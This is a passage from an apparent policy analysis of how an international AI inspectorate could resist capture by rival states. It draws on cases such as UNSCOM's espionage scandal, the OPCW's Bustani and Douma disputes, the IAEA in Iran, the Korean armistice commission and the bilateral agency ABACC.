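The IAEA is a better precedent for an authority that dealt with dangers from third parties. The United States and China might both want to stop other states or terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons, much as the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They could offer other countries advanced chips or models in return for inspection. But nuclear suppliers could withhold fuel from a country that broke its promises, whereas nobody can take back an AI model once people have copied it. Countries subject to inspection would also ask, as India did, why the leading powers were exempt.

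Time is another difficulty. Moscow came to support inspection nearly ten years after Eisenhower's speech, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect only in 1970. AI developers may produce several generations of models in the time diplomats need to agree on a statute.

Vienna's success is also weaker evidence about hosting than it seems. For most of the Cold War, a leak from the IAEA's headquarters could have embarrassed Norway or Japan, but Washington and Moscow would have learned very little from it about each other's weapons.

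## What happens when inspectors are suspected of serving one side?

Inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s held far more dangerous secrets than the early IAEA did. They visited Saddam Hussein's offices and palaces, and the United States bombed Iraq several times that decade. Iraq accused them of spying for Washington, and the charge turned out to be largely right, although Iraq had also lied to them for years about its weapons. Later disputes over chemical weapons in Syria and uranium in Iran are harder to judge because governments still disagree about what the evidence proves.

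### American antennas in a UN camera system

In April 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to verify this and gave the nuclear work to the IAEA. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors and paid them. More than 40 countries helped, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999), but few could supply the spy planes and listening equipment that UNSCOM came to rely on as Iraq hid more. Iraq did not admit to a biological weapons programme until 1995.

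Iraq had long complained that the United States used UNSCOM's access for espionage. Iraq stopped inspections in August 1998 and all monitoring in October. UNSCOM left in December, just before American and British air strikes. In January, Gellman (1999) reported in *Annan Suspicious Of UNSCOM Role* that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had obtained what he considered convincing evidence that inspectors had helped the United States eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership. In an article reposted by the Global Policy Forum, Annan's spokesman denied that Annan had any such evidence.

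The US government confirmed part of the story. At UNSCOM's request, it had installed equipment to intercept the coded radio messages of Iraq's security services. It gave UNSCOM's leaders the intelligence about weapons and kept the rest, which reportedly helped it choose targets for the December strikes. American officials blamed Iraq for using the same organisations to guard both its weapons and its regime, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*.

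A second operation was harder to defend. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and inspectors drove out to collect the tapes until March 1996, when radio relay stations began sending the pictures to Baghdad. *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999), which drew on unnamed officials and classified documents, reported that American technicians built these stations and hid antennas in them to intercept the Iraqi army's microwave communications. At least two of the technicians worked for the CIA. The engineer in charge told UNSCOM very little and clashed repeatedly with its director of operations, an American colonel whom Washington eventually recalled.

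US officials had considered the danger that their eavesdropping would discredit international inspections, but they thought it was unlikely to be discovered. An Iranian agent in Baghdad did notice encrypted transmissions and guessed that the Americans were eavesdropping from the UN's offices. Britain intercepted the agent's message and asked the US National Security Agency about it, but got no explanation.

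Richard Butler, the Australian who then led UNSCOM, publicly denied that it had spied for anyone. In private, Gellman reported, Butler said that if the account was true, he and his predecessor, Rolf Ekeus, had been "played for suckers". Ekeus doubted the account because Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and should have found any antennas. Washington stopped issuing categorical denials and declined to comment on the details. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, points out that, unlike the confirmed operation, this one was run without UNSCOM's knowledge and for a purpose unrelated to banned weapons.

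The evidence came from the American side, which had no obvious reason to invent it. Nobody has shown that the spying distorted UNSCOM's findings. In the earlier worked example's terms, the antennas raised *s*, the harm from exposed secrets, without hiding anyone's cheating. Even with honest inspectors, the same could happen in AI if American engineers built the devices that monitored Chinese data centres, or the reverse.

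### What did UNSCOM's successor change?

UNSCOM never returned to Iraq. Russia called for its abolition, and in December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). No member voted against the change, but Russia, China, France and Malaysia abstained.

Earlier that year a United Nations panel under the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim had recommended hiring more inspectors directly and analysing more evidence in-house. UNMOVIC's first head, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, turned this advice into rules. Under the plan the United Nations (2000) published, UNMOVIC would pay its own staff, who could not take instructions from any government. Experts on a government's payroll could serve only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval. Governments could pass intelligence to Blix and one designated office, but UNMOVIC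 would give them none in return. It would also accredit a network of outside laboratories. Its money came from Iraqi oil sales, as UNMOVIC (2002) explains, so it did not depend on donations from the governments most interested in its findings.

Blix also changed how the inspectors worked. UNSCOM's teams had gone to an American base in Bahrain to be briefed before inspections and questioned afterwards. UNMOVIC's teams travelled through Cyprus instead, and their training covered Iraqi history and culture.

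Ardery (2000), in *U-N Iraq Arms Inspections*, reported that the new staffing rules were meant to answer Iraq's complaint about spies, but Iraq still refused to cooperate. Iraq let inspectors in only in late 2002, when American forces were gathering nearby and the Security Council had unanimously threatened serious consequences. UNMOVIC then carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in 111 days, and Iraq did not deny its inspectors access to any site, according to the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back*. But Iraq still obstructed private interviews with scientists, and Blix listed at least 100 questions it had not answered.

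UNMOVIC found no hidden stockpiles. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) called its assessments "remarkably close to what has since been found". UNMOVIC's independence had made it more credible to many governments, but not to the United States and Britain, which invaded in March 2003 before the inspectors had finished.

The reform protected inspections from one government's influence but made them more dependent on several governments. The Washington Institute argued that it gave the Security Council more control over UNMOVIC than the Council had had over UNSCOM, so inspections could succeed only while the Council's members supported them.

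### The removal of José Bustani

The United States influenced the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, much more openly, by persuading its members to dismiss its director. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, had led the organisation since it began work in 1997, and the members had reappointed him unanimously in 2000, a year before his first term ended. Early in 2002, the United States began a campaign to remove him.

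American officials accused Bustani of arrogance, incompetence and bias, and the State Department circulated a list of 30 complaints. Bustani replied that he was being punished for his independence, especially for trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have let OPCW inspectors into Baghdad. The Sun Journal reported that a former deputy of John Bolton, the US official who led the campaign, later said Bolton thought Bustani "had to go", particularly because of the Iraq plan. The deputy's account supports Bustani's explanation of the timing, but it does not show that all the complaints about his management were false.

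Bustani's critics also questioned his independence. In a statement published by the OPCW, one delegation compared two texts from 5 April 2002. Bustani had publicly promised not to give the biggest contributors special treatment, but that same day he had sent a note to the United States alone about ways to make the meeting on his removal unnecessary.

A first motion of no confidence in the OPCW's director failed in March in the Executive Council, the organisation's smaller governing body. The vote was 17 to 5 in favour, with 18 abstentions, but the motion needed two-thirds of all the council's members. The United States then called a special session of the whole membership. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) reports that the motion passed there on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Abstentions did not count towards the two-thirds majority,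 so a third of the OPCW's 145 members could dismiss its director. Disarmament Diplomacy's *OPWC Searches For New Director-General after Bustani Dismissal* (2002) lists the seven states against as Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia.

Money probably affected the vote to remove Bustani as director-general of the OPCW. The United States paid over a fifth of the organisation's budget and reportedly threatened to withhold its contribution, according to the Acronym Institute (2002). The organisation's legal adviser had concluded that members could not remove a director in mid-term, and Bustani circulated that opinion in the OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002).

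Bustani took the case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. In July 2003, the tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* set aside the dismissal and awarded him damages. The judges reasoned that international officials could not be independent if members could dismiss them at will for a vague loss of confidence. *Casenote*, a legal commentary on the ruling, notes that it was unusual for judges to overrule a decision by an organisation's whole membership. They could do so because the director was an employee as well as a political office-holder. But an Argentine diplomat, Rogelio Pfirter, had already taken over, and Bustani did not get the job back.

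This was a form of capture at the top, or at least the removal of an obstacle. It gave Russia an argument to use when it rejected later OPCW findings, though it did not prove that those findings were biased.

### Who attacked Douma?

On 7 April 2018, 43 people died in an attack on Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. Western governments said that Syrian government forces had used chlorine. Syria and its ally Russia said that rebels or rescue workers had staged the scene. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets on 14 April, a week before OPCW inspectors reached the site. From then on, the three governments had a stake in what the inspectors found, as Syria and Russia already did.

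At that time the OPCW could establish whether chemical weapons had been used in Syria, but not who had used them. A separate joint OPCW-UN team had begun naming culprits in 2016, blaming the Syrian government for some attacks and the Islamic State group for others. Russia called the team's work unprofessional and in late 2017 vetoed the renewal of its mandate. Britain then proposed that the OPCW identify culprits itself, and in June 2018 the organisation's members agreed by 82 votes to 24.

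Russia objected that the treaty gave the OPCW technical duties and that only the Security Council could assign blame. The argument had some legal force, since the treaty did not expressly mention naming attackers. The proposal's supporters answered that the treaty required members to take the measures needed to ensure compliance, and that the Security Council could not act while Russia used its veto to protect Syria. For Russia, the vote moved a sensitive decision from the Security Council, where it had a veto, to the OPCW, where it was outnumbered.

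In March 2019 the OPCW's fact-finding team reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon in Douma. Soon afterwards, somebody leaked an assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer, who thought two gas cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Later leaks showed that another member of the team had protested that an early draft misrepresented the evidence. Russia took the leaks as proof that managers had suppressed inconvenient findings to justify the Western strikes.

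The OPCW's director, Fernando Arias, ordered an inquiry into the leaks and published its results in February 2020. According to the inquiry, one of the two dissenting inspectors had played only a minor supporting role, and the other had left before most of the analysis was done. Arias said the two could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. The OPCW did not hold the open scientific hearing that the dissenters wanted. In October 2020, Russia invited Bustani to speak in their support at the Security Council, but Western members blocked him, so the Russian ambassador read out Bustani's statement.

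The investigators appointed under the 2018 decision answered the technical objections more directly. In January 2023 they reported reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. They had considered 70 samples, 66 witness statements and computer models of how the cylinders fell, and had tested the claim that someone staged the attack. Russia rejected this report as well.

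The OPCW's case is much stronger than Russia's. The later team examined the dissenters' alternative and explained why the evidence did not fit it, and the Syrian government had a record of misleading inspectors. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government promised to help the OPCW find and destroy what remained of the chemical programme, which Assad had claimed to have given up. Still, some criticism of the first report had a basis. Scientists inside the organisation did disagree, and outsiders learned of it from leaks, which made an ordinary professional dispute look like a cover-up.

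### Iran and the IAEA since June 2025

The third dispute is still unresolved. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations, for the first time in almost 20 years. The board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. The finding rested on a report in which the director general, Rafael Grossi, concluded that Iran had failed to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The next day Israel attacked Iran, including its nuclear facilities, and on 22 June the United States bombed its main enrichment sites.

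Iranian officials accused Grossi of writing a biased report that gave Israel a pretext for war, and of failing to condemn the attacks. Iranian media published documents that they said came from Israel and proved he had passed it confidential information. Some in Iran called him an Israeli agent, and a hardline newspaper demanded his execution. Parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

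Grossi replied that the report contained little that was new and had not caused the war. On the day of the first attack, he had said that nobody should ever strike nuclear facilities. The Board had requested the report the previous November at the urging of Western members, so Grossi did not choose its timing. A few days after the first strikes, he said that inspectors had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a bomb, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that he was working for Israel. Iranian officials asked why he had not said this more clearly before the vote. Outsiders have been unable to authenticate the documents about leaks.

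Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on a procedure for resuming inspections. Iran declared the agreement void within weeks, after European governments restored UN sanctions. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader. A preliminary deal to end that war followed in June, and Grossi said that Iran's promise not to build a nuclear weapon would need "very strong" verification (Al-Monitor, *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification*, 2026).

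By November 2026, inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites. The only inspections of the previous quarter took place at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The IAEA last put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kilograms, enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors should check such material every month but had not been able to since the first war. They also did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which they had been due to visit on the day the strikes began.

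The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and quoted Grossi's view that no technical obstacle kept inspectors away. Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, answered that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, as reported by the Iranian state broadcaster (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). In September Iran had called normal inspections while under attack "materially impracticable" (Press TV, *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression*, 2026).

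Iran also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and insisted that nobody misuse what inspectors learned. A confidential IAEA report records these objections, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). In the report, the agency encouraged Iran to consider gradual technical steps towards the inspectors' return.

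Iran has reason to fear inspections even if every inspector is honest. The United States and Israel could use an accurate report on where it keeps its uranium to choose what to bomb. But uncertainty about the uranium gives Iran something to bargain with. Grossi said in November that Tehran now tied the inspectors' return to a wider agreement, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026). Both motives give Iran reason to refuse inspections, and an outsider cannot tell from the refusal how much each one matters.

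### How can outsiders tell capture from accusation?

An inspectorate is captured if it serves one side, whether or not anyone believes it does. A state can sincerely suspect an honest inspectorate. An accusation is strategic if the state would make it even if it thought the inspectors honest, because it wants them gone or their findings ignored. Capture, suspicion and strategic accusation can occur together. Iraq's charge against UNSCOM was true, Iraq probably believed it, and Iraq used it to protect itself from scrutiny.

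An accusation that inspectors serve a rival is stronger evidence when the accuser has nothing to hide. Suppose, using invented numbers, that other governments think there is a 20% chance that a rival has captured an inspectorate. A state hiding banned weapons might make the accusation 90% of the time whether or not it was true, so its accusation should leave their estimate at 20%. A state with nothing to hide might accuse a captured inspectorate 80% of the time and an honest one only 10% of the time, so its accusation should raise their estimate to 67%.

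Governments can rarely tell whether a state that accuses inspectors of spying is sincere or has something to hide, but whom it shuts out offers a clue. When Iraq stopped inspections in August 1998, it excluded the IAEA as well as UNSCOM, although the later spying reports concerned only UNSCOM. That suggests spying was not its only concern. Iran has let the IAEA into Bushehr, so it does not seem to object to every inspector from the agency. It objects to inspections at the sites its enemies bombed, where it also has the most to hide.

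The remedy an accuser proposes can also be evidence of the accuser's motives. Iraq wanted sanctions lifted before it would discuss new inspections, and turned UNMOVIC away although the reforms answered its complaint about staff. Russia proposed a new team for Syria in 2018 but wanted the Security Council to judge the team's findings, which would have given Russia a veto over any conclusion about its ally. Russia may sincerely believe that only the Council has the right to judge such findings, but its proposal would have made the investigators easier to block without making them more accurate.

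Independent evidence is the best guide when it exists. American officials and documents supported the charge against UNSCOM, a court ruled on Bustani's dismissal, and internal papers confirmed that OPCW inspectors disagreed about Douma. Nothing comparable supports the claim that Grossi gave secrets to Israel. But well-run espionage leaves little evidence, and the antennas in Iraq stayed hidden from the public for about three years, so a lack of proof should lower a government's suspicion without removing it.

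### Which repairs made a difference?

Employing its own staff appears to have helped UNMOVIC keep out agents like those reported inside UNSCOM's teams, since no comparable account has emerged. The reform could not stop governments from spying on the inspectorate from outside, and Blix later said he suspected the Americans had bugged his office and home. It also did not win over Iraq, but it gave other members of the Security Council less reason to accept Iraq's excuse, which may have made their unanimous vote in 2002 easier.

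Laboratories that more than one side could trust had a clearer effect. The OPCW divides samples from suspected attacks among at least two laboratories, chosen from a network that includes Russian, Chinese and American ones. It adds control samples to catch mistakes. In April 2018 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that a Swiss laboratory had found a different nerve-affecting chemical, BZ, in samples from the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Within days, the OPCW explained that the BZ came from a control sample it had prepared. Russia still denied responsibility for the poisoning, but the OPCW could answer Lavrov's technical claim from its own records.

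The IAEA can also use its own sampling to check information from a hostile source. In 2018 Israel publicly identified a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, as a secret nuclear store. The agency took samples there and found uranium particles, so its case no longer depended on Israel's word. Iran answered that the traces might be the result of sabotage, and laboratory analysis cannot show who left them.

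Sharing samples protects an inspected state against a false laboratory result, because the chemical weapons treaty lets the state keep part of each sample and test it. This did little to settle the dispute over the Douma attack, which was mainly about how the cylinders had arrived and what the traces of chlorine meant. Publishing methods might have helped more if the OPCW had set out the disagreement in its first report. The OPCW took until nearly five years after the attack to answer in detail the theory that someone had staged it, and by then few governments were still undecided.

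These repairs mostly influenced states that were not party to the quarrel. The OPCW kept its majorities, and in 2021 its members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. In 2023 Russia failed for the first time to win re-election to the Executive Council. An organisation can carry on when the accuser is outnumbered and the other members can work without it. An AI authority could not if the accuser were the United States or China, because even if most members rejected the charge, inspectors would still be locked out of the data centres that mattered most.

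## Can rivals run a body jointly instead of giving it to a neutral party?

A government that distrusts every neutral inspector can ask to appoint its own. The United States and China might each choose half the staff of an AI authority, on the assumption that nobody is impartial and that each side's people will watch the other's. A balanced body like this admits the partisans that a neutral one would try to exclude, but prevents either side from taking control.

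The usual drawback of an even split is deadlock. If both halves must agree before the authority can report a violation, the cheating state's appointees can block every report. In the earlier worked example, such an authority would be no better than having no inspector. If the rival's appointees also took home secrets worth 0.5, a state should hold back only if the chance that its rival would do the same was at least 93%, up from 86%. But even if the authority publishes nothing, each side's inspectors can tell their own government what they saw, provided the other side lets them see anything.

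### The Korean armistice commission

The armistice of 27 July 1953, which stopped the Korean War, barred both sides from bringing in troops or weapons except to replace those they already had. It set up the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to check that they complied. The American-led United Nations Command named Sweden and Switzerland as members, and the North Korean and Chinese commanders named Poland and Czechoslovakia, both allies of the Soviet Union. The *Agreement between the Commander-in-Chief, United Nations Command, on the one hand* (The World and Japan Database, 1953) defined a neutral country as one whose combat forces had not taken part in the war.

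Each of the four countries sent one senior officer, and the two pairs supplied equal numbers to 20 inspection teams. Ten teams watched ports of entry, five on each side, and ten stayed in reserve to investigate reported violations. The armistice provided no fifth member to break a tie. If inspectors on a team disagreed, they could write separate reports, but these counted "as informational only".

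*The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006) reports that the teams saw little in the North. They had to announce checks two hours ahead, could not examine original documents and inspected only the trains that North Korea had declared. In November 1953 a party of about 30 found boxes of apples when it searched the railway station at Sinuiju, on the Chinese border.

The month before, the United Nations Command had asked the commission to investigate a report that North Korea was smuggling in jet fighters inside containers. The Polish and Czechoslovak members delayed the trip. When a team reached the airfield, it found no such containers, and the base commander refused to show the Swiss member the flight records, which might have revealed when the fighters at the base had arrived. The Czechoslovaks wanted to report that the planes had been there since the war. The Swedes and Swiss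 would not sign that report, so the commission reported nothing.

According to Jonsson, inspections in South Korea worked at first, but from April 1954 the United Nations Command imposed restrictions much like the North's. Time magazine, by contrast, wrote in 1956 that the teams had "freely ranged South Korea". The South Korean government had never accepted the commission as neutral, Jonsson writes, and around the new year of 1955 its police chief urged the Poles and Czechoslovaks to leave because nobody could guarantee their safety.

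On 31 May 1956 the United Nations Command announced that it was suspending inspections in the South. It complained that it had filed 1,969 reports on combat equipment while North Korea had filed only 162, none of which mentioned aircraft. According to *Expulsion in Korea*, a news report in Papers Past, the communist side offered to accept a temporary withdrawal if teams could still visit the South occasionally, but the Command refused. All the teams had left their posts by 12 June. A year later the Command also renounced the ban on new weapons, and the United States prepared to bring in nuclear ones. North Korea had probably been rearming in secret, but the Americans also had their own reasons for wanting the inspectors gone.

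In effect, only one side had appointed neutral members. Sweden and Switzerland thought the commission was useless and were willing to close it, but they refused to walk out when Washington pressed them to, partly because they did not want to damage their relations with China and the Soviet Union. The other side had appointed friends, Poland and Czechoslovakia, which supported North Korea far more consistently.

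The commission still exists, but its inspections never resumed. Dodis, which publishes Swiss diplomatic documents, describes the commission's role since 1956 as mere presence. Czechoslovakia's part ended in 1993 and Poland's delegation left the northern side in 1995, after both countries had abandoned communism and North Korea no longer regarded them as friends. Swedish and Swiss officers remain at Panmunjom, on the border, where they deal with the United Nations Command but have no contact with North Korea.

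An AI commission of two American allies and two friends of China could fail in the same way if the inspected government controlled access and its friends on the commission could block a joint report. But the Korean case does not show that every balanced inspectorate must fail, because the two sides had just fought a war and both soon wanted to rearm.

### "No neutral men"

In September 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded that the UN replace its Secretary-General with three people, one each from the communist, Western and neutral countries. Each would have a veto. The plan became known as the troika, after a Russian sleigh drawn by three horses.

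The dispute began in the Congo. Belgium had sent troops there days after its former colony became independent, and the Congolese government asked the UN for military help. UN forces arrived in July 1960, but the elected prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, lost power in September and his enemies murdered him the following January. Khrushchev accused the Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld of Sweden, of using UN troops to help the colonial powers.

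The United Nations' *882nd Plenary Meeting* (1960) records Khrushchev's argument to the General Assembly on 3 October that one person could not interpret the UN's decisions fairly for three groups of states with different ideas of right and wrong. He said there had never been any saints on earth. He admitted that the West "would have no faith" in a communist Secretary-General, and asked why Moscow should then believe in the impartiality of a Western one. He answered the objection that three heads would paralyse the UN by saying that a decision against one group's interests was unrealistic anyway, since the other groups were no longer strong enough to impose it.

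Khrushchev seems to have wanted more than Hammarskjöld's removal. In *Instructions of N. S. Khrushchev to the CPSU CC* (1961), he told Soviet officials that any successor under the existing structure would also be a "stooge" of the colonial powers. The American columnist Walter Lippmann reported him as saying that "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men".

In his Oxford lecture *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, Hammarskjöld (1961) accepted part of this. He said that international officials, like judges, have sympathies and ideals but can learn to keep them out of their decisions. He later said that there was no neutral man, but that a person of integrity could take "neutral action". An official could take a stand on a controversial matter and still be neutral in this sense, as long as no national interest or ideology had influenced the decision.

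As practical safeguards, Hammarskjöld said the Secretary-General should follow the UN Charter, international law and earlier decisions, report fully to member states, and consult committees of governments with opposing views. He also said most staff should have permanent careers at the UN, because an official on loan from a government depends on that government for the next job. He thought the UN would struggle to remain international if more than about a third of its staff were on short-term loan.

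Hammarskjöld's own account of the Congo shows the limits of this defence. The Security Council had authorised him in a single paragraph to give the Congolese government military assistance. The government then split into factions that each claimed to be the lawful government, and member states backed different ones. The Council could not agree on what to do, so he had to act on his own judgement. However honest he was, the side that lost had reason to see his choice as political. The director of an AI authority would be in the same position if the treaty banned "dangerous" training without defining it. A numerical limit on computing power would leave the director much less to decide.

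According to Time's *The Three Horses*, Khrushchev told President Kennedy in 1961 that the troika was not negotiable, and Soviet delegates demanded the same arrangement in talks on Laos and on a nuclear test ban. In test-ban inspections, it would have let a state under suspicion veto the investigation, which is a worse problem than the one Khrushchev proposed it to solve.

Few neutral countries supported the troika, although it promised them a third of the power. Hammarskjöld rejected both the troika and a milder proposal from neutral countries to give him three deputies, one from each bloc. He died in a plane crash that September. Within weeks, according to *Soviet ‘Troika’ Plan Dropped* (Papers Past), the Soviet Union accepted a single acting head who would work with three deputies but could overrule them. In November the UN appointed U Thant of Burma, who had called the troika a way to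 weaken the organisation. The rivals thus settled on one person from a neutral country, with advisers from both camps.

### The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal

The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal was part of the January 1981 agreement that freed the American hostages in Iran. Revolutionaries had seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and the United States had frozen Iran's assets in response. The two governments would not deal with each other directly, so Algeria recorded each side's commitments in two declarations, according to the tribunal.

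The tribunal sits in The Hague and has nine judges. Iran and the United States each appoint three, and these six choose three more from other countries. If they cannot agree, an outside authority chooses them. Panels of three, with one judge from each group, heard most cases, and two votes were enough for a decision. The judge from a third country therefore needed only one colleague's support, and the losing side could not block the result.

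Relations between the judges were terrible. Shafeiei (1983), one of the Iranian judges, accused a French colleague of "lies, hypocrisy and duplicity" and explained in memos why he had not signed several decisions, which stood anyway. On 3 September 1984, Shafeiei and another Iranian judge, Mahmoud Kashani, physically attacked Nils Mangård, a Swedish judge whom Iran had already tried to remove for bias. The tribunal suspended its hearings, and the United States formally challenged both attackers. Iran replaced them before the outside authority ruled on the challenges, and the tribunal went back to work.

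By 2014 the Iran–US tribunal had dealt with all of the more than 3,900 private claims it had received, but some disputes between the governments were still pending. It ordered Iran to pay Americans around $2.5 billion and the United States to pay Iranians more than $1 billion, according to Wikipedia's *Iran–United States Claims Tribunal*.

The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal needed a secured fund as well as voting rules to get American claimants paid. The 1981 agreement put $1 billion of Iran's frozen money into an account at a Dutch bank to pay successful claims, and Iran had to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million. Iran therefore could not avoid paying by boycotting the tribunal, and the Iranian judges could help their country more by staying to contest the claims. Iran let the account fall below the minimum in late 1992, and in 2000 the tribunal ruled that it had broken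 its promise. By then American claimants had collected most of their awards.

A court like this could settle disputes between Washington and Beijing over what AI inspectors had found. The Hague tribunal shows that such a court can survive years of hostility and even violence between its judges. But the tribunal ruled on financial claims about past events. It did not have to enter secret sites, and neither country's security depended on any one decision.

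### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

In the 1970s and 1980s Argentina and Brazil both kept nuclear plants outside full international inspection. Neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered unfair. They were regional rivals, and each had reason to wonder what the other's armed forces were building.

Presidents Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and José Sarney of Brazil met at the border in 1985, soon after military rule had ended in both countries. Over the next few years they toured each other's uranium enrichment plants, which had been among their most closely guarded sites. On 18 July 1991 the two governments agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created a joint agency, ABACC, to check that they did.

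Brazil and Argentina send inspectors to each other's nuclear plants. The inspectors compare each plant's records with the nuclear material there, under a common accounting system. ABACC lists 98 inspectors and 45 surveillance cameras. The agency has no judges or members from third countries, but the IAEA inspects the same plants under a separate agreement with ABACC and the two governments. If Argentina and Brazil agreed to hide something, the IAEA might find it.

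This arrangement shows that rivals can let each other's experts into sensitive plants without revealing every secret. Brazil, for instance, put screens around its enrichment machines to protect their design, and in 2004 it negotiated with the IAEA over how much inspectors needed to see.

But ABACC is "the world's only bilateral" agency of its kind, as Dunlap notes in *ABACC to the future*. No other rivals have copied it in more than three decades. Argentina and Brazil had unusually good conditions, since neither had a bomb to give up and both new civilian governments wanted control over what their armed forces had been doing. They had also built some trust before they created the agency. In AI, the equivalent would be for American and Chinese experts to tour each other's laboratories for several years before anybody drafted an inspection treaty.

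### The East-West institute near Vienna

In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson backed a plan for an institute where researchers from both sides of the Cold War would study problems that all industrial countries shared, such as pollution and the management of large organisations. *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald, 1998) traces the six years of negotiation that followed. The main political obstacle was East Germany, which the West did not recognise as a state. The negotiators avoided this problem by making the institute formally nongovernmental, with scientific academies and similar organisations as members. Twelve such organisations founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in October 1972.

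The superpowers divided control between them. A Soviet chaired the council and an American was director, each superpower paid a third of the budget, and the voting rules gave each bloc an effective veto. The Americans had wanted to put it in London or Paris, while the Soviets wanted Vienna, partly because Austria was neutral. Laxenburg, just outside Vienna, won largely because the Austrian offer was cheaper and France would have required a formal treaty.

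Joint control was a nuisance. Every cheque from the first director, Howard Raiffa, needed a second signature from a Soviet deputy who was often in Moscow. Raiffa persuaded the Ford Foundation to provide a separate fund, spent from it as needed and then asked the council to refill it, which the council always did. The council also avoided sensitive subjects. In 1974 it rejected a summer study related to the law of the sea negotiations as too political.

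IIASA protected itself against spying by doing no confidential research, and Raiffa never locked his office. Even so, in 1981 a British magazine accused the institute's Soviet secretary of espionage. He denied it but resigned. The Reagan administration, which had already tried to cut IIASA's funding, withdrew all support in 1982. It complained of Soviet abuse of the institute and also wanted to protest martial law in Poland. Meadows, an American environmental scientist, called the spying charge "laughable". McDonald is more cautious, reporting that people still disagree about what the classified evidence shows.

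Because IIASA was nongovernmental, the US government could stop paying without ending American membership. The US National Academy of Sciences left, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences replaced it in 1983. The new member raised 57% of that year's dues from private sources. The Soviet side paid its full $1.92 million, although Moscow had also come close to leaving. The White House renewed its support at the end of 1989, as the Cold War was ending.

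A joint institute for AI safety research could copy much of what IIASA did, as long as it worked on methods that both countries were willing to publish. It would probably be cheap enough to survive a political crisis. But McDonald found little evidence that the understanding researchers gained at IIASA systematically influenced government policy, so such an institute might do good science without making an agreement on AI more likely. An inspectorate would have to handle secrets, so it could not protect itself by avoiding them.

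### What kept the working bodies from deadlock?

The Korean armistice also created a second commission, made up of the same four countries plus India, which took the chair. It took custody of more than 22,000 prisoners held by the United Nations Command who did not want to go home. The two sides had argued over their fate for more than a year. This commission could decide by majority, and Indian troops guarded the prisoners. Its members quarrelled constantly, and most prisoners never attended the interviews at which their own side was supposed to persuade them to return. But the commission finished its work in early 1954 without the war restarting.

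A tie-breaking vote is worth much more when a third party already holds what is needed to carry out the decision. India had the deciding vote, and its soldiers already held the people in dispute. The claims tribunal had judges from third countries and money in a Dutch bank. The inspectors in Korea had neither a tie-breaker nor control over what they were inspecting. A fifth member could have helped outvote the Poles and Czechoslovaks, but could not have opened a railway wagon that North Korea wanted to keep shut.

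Little in AI can be held this way. The United States and China could each deposit money abroad and forfeit it if they refused an inspection, but a government that expected to win a decisive lead would accept losing a few billion dollars. They could also place some of their chips in a jointly guarded data centre, but each would keep many more at home.

ABACC and IIASA worked without a tie-breaker because their members wanted the results and kept to tasks on which they could usually agree. Shared interest can disappear when a government changes, as it did at IIASA in 1981. The institute survived the loss of funding, but an AI inspectorate could not continue if it lost access.

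Joint control therefore best suits research, exchanging accident reports (perhaps through the AI dialogue between Washington and Beijing), and hearing disputes with the help of judges from third countries. In a joint inspectorate, each side's inspectors should be free to report to their own government without the other side's consent, which would remove the veto that crippled the Korean teams. Their reports would be enough for the two rivals to decide whether to keep an agreement. Other countries would have little reason to believe either government's version, so the inspectorate would also need members from third countries who could publish their own findings. Those members would need offices, records and an employer that neither rival controlled.

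## What power does a host country have over a body on its soil?

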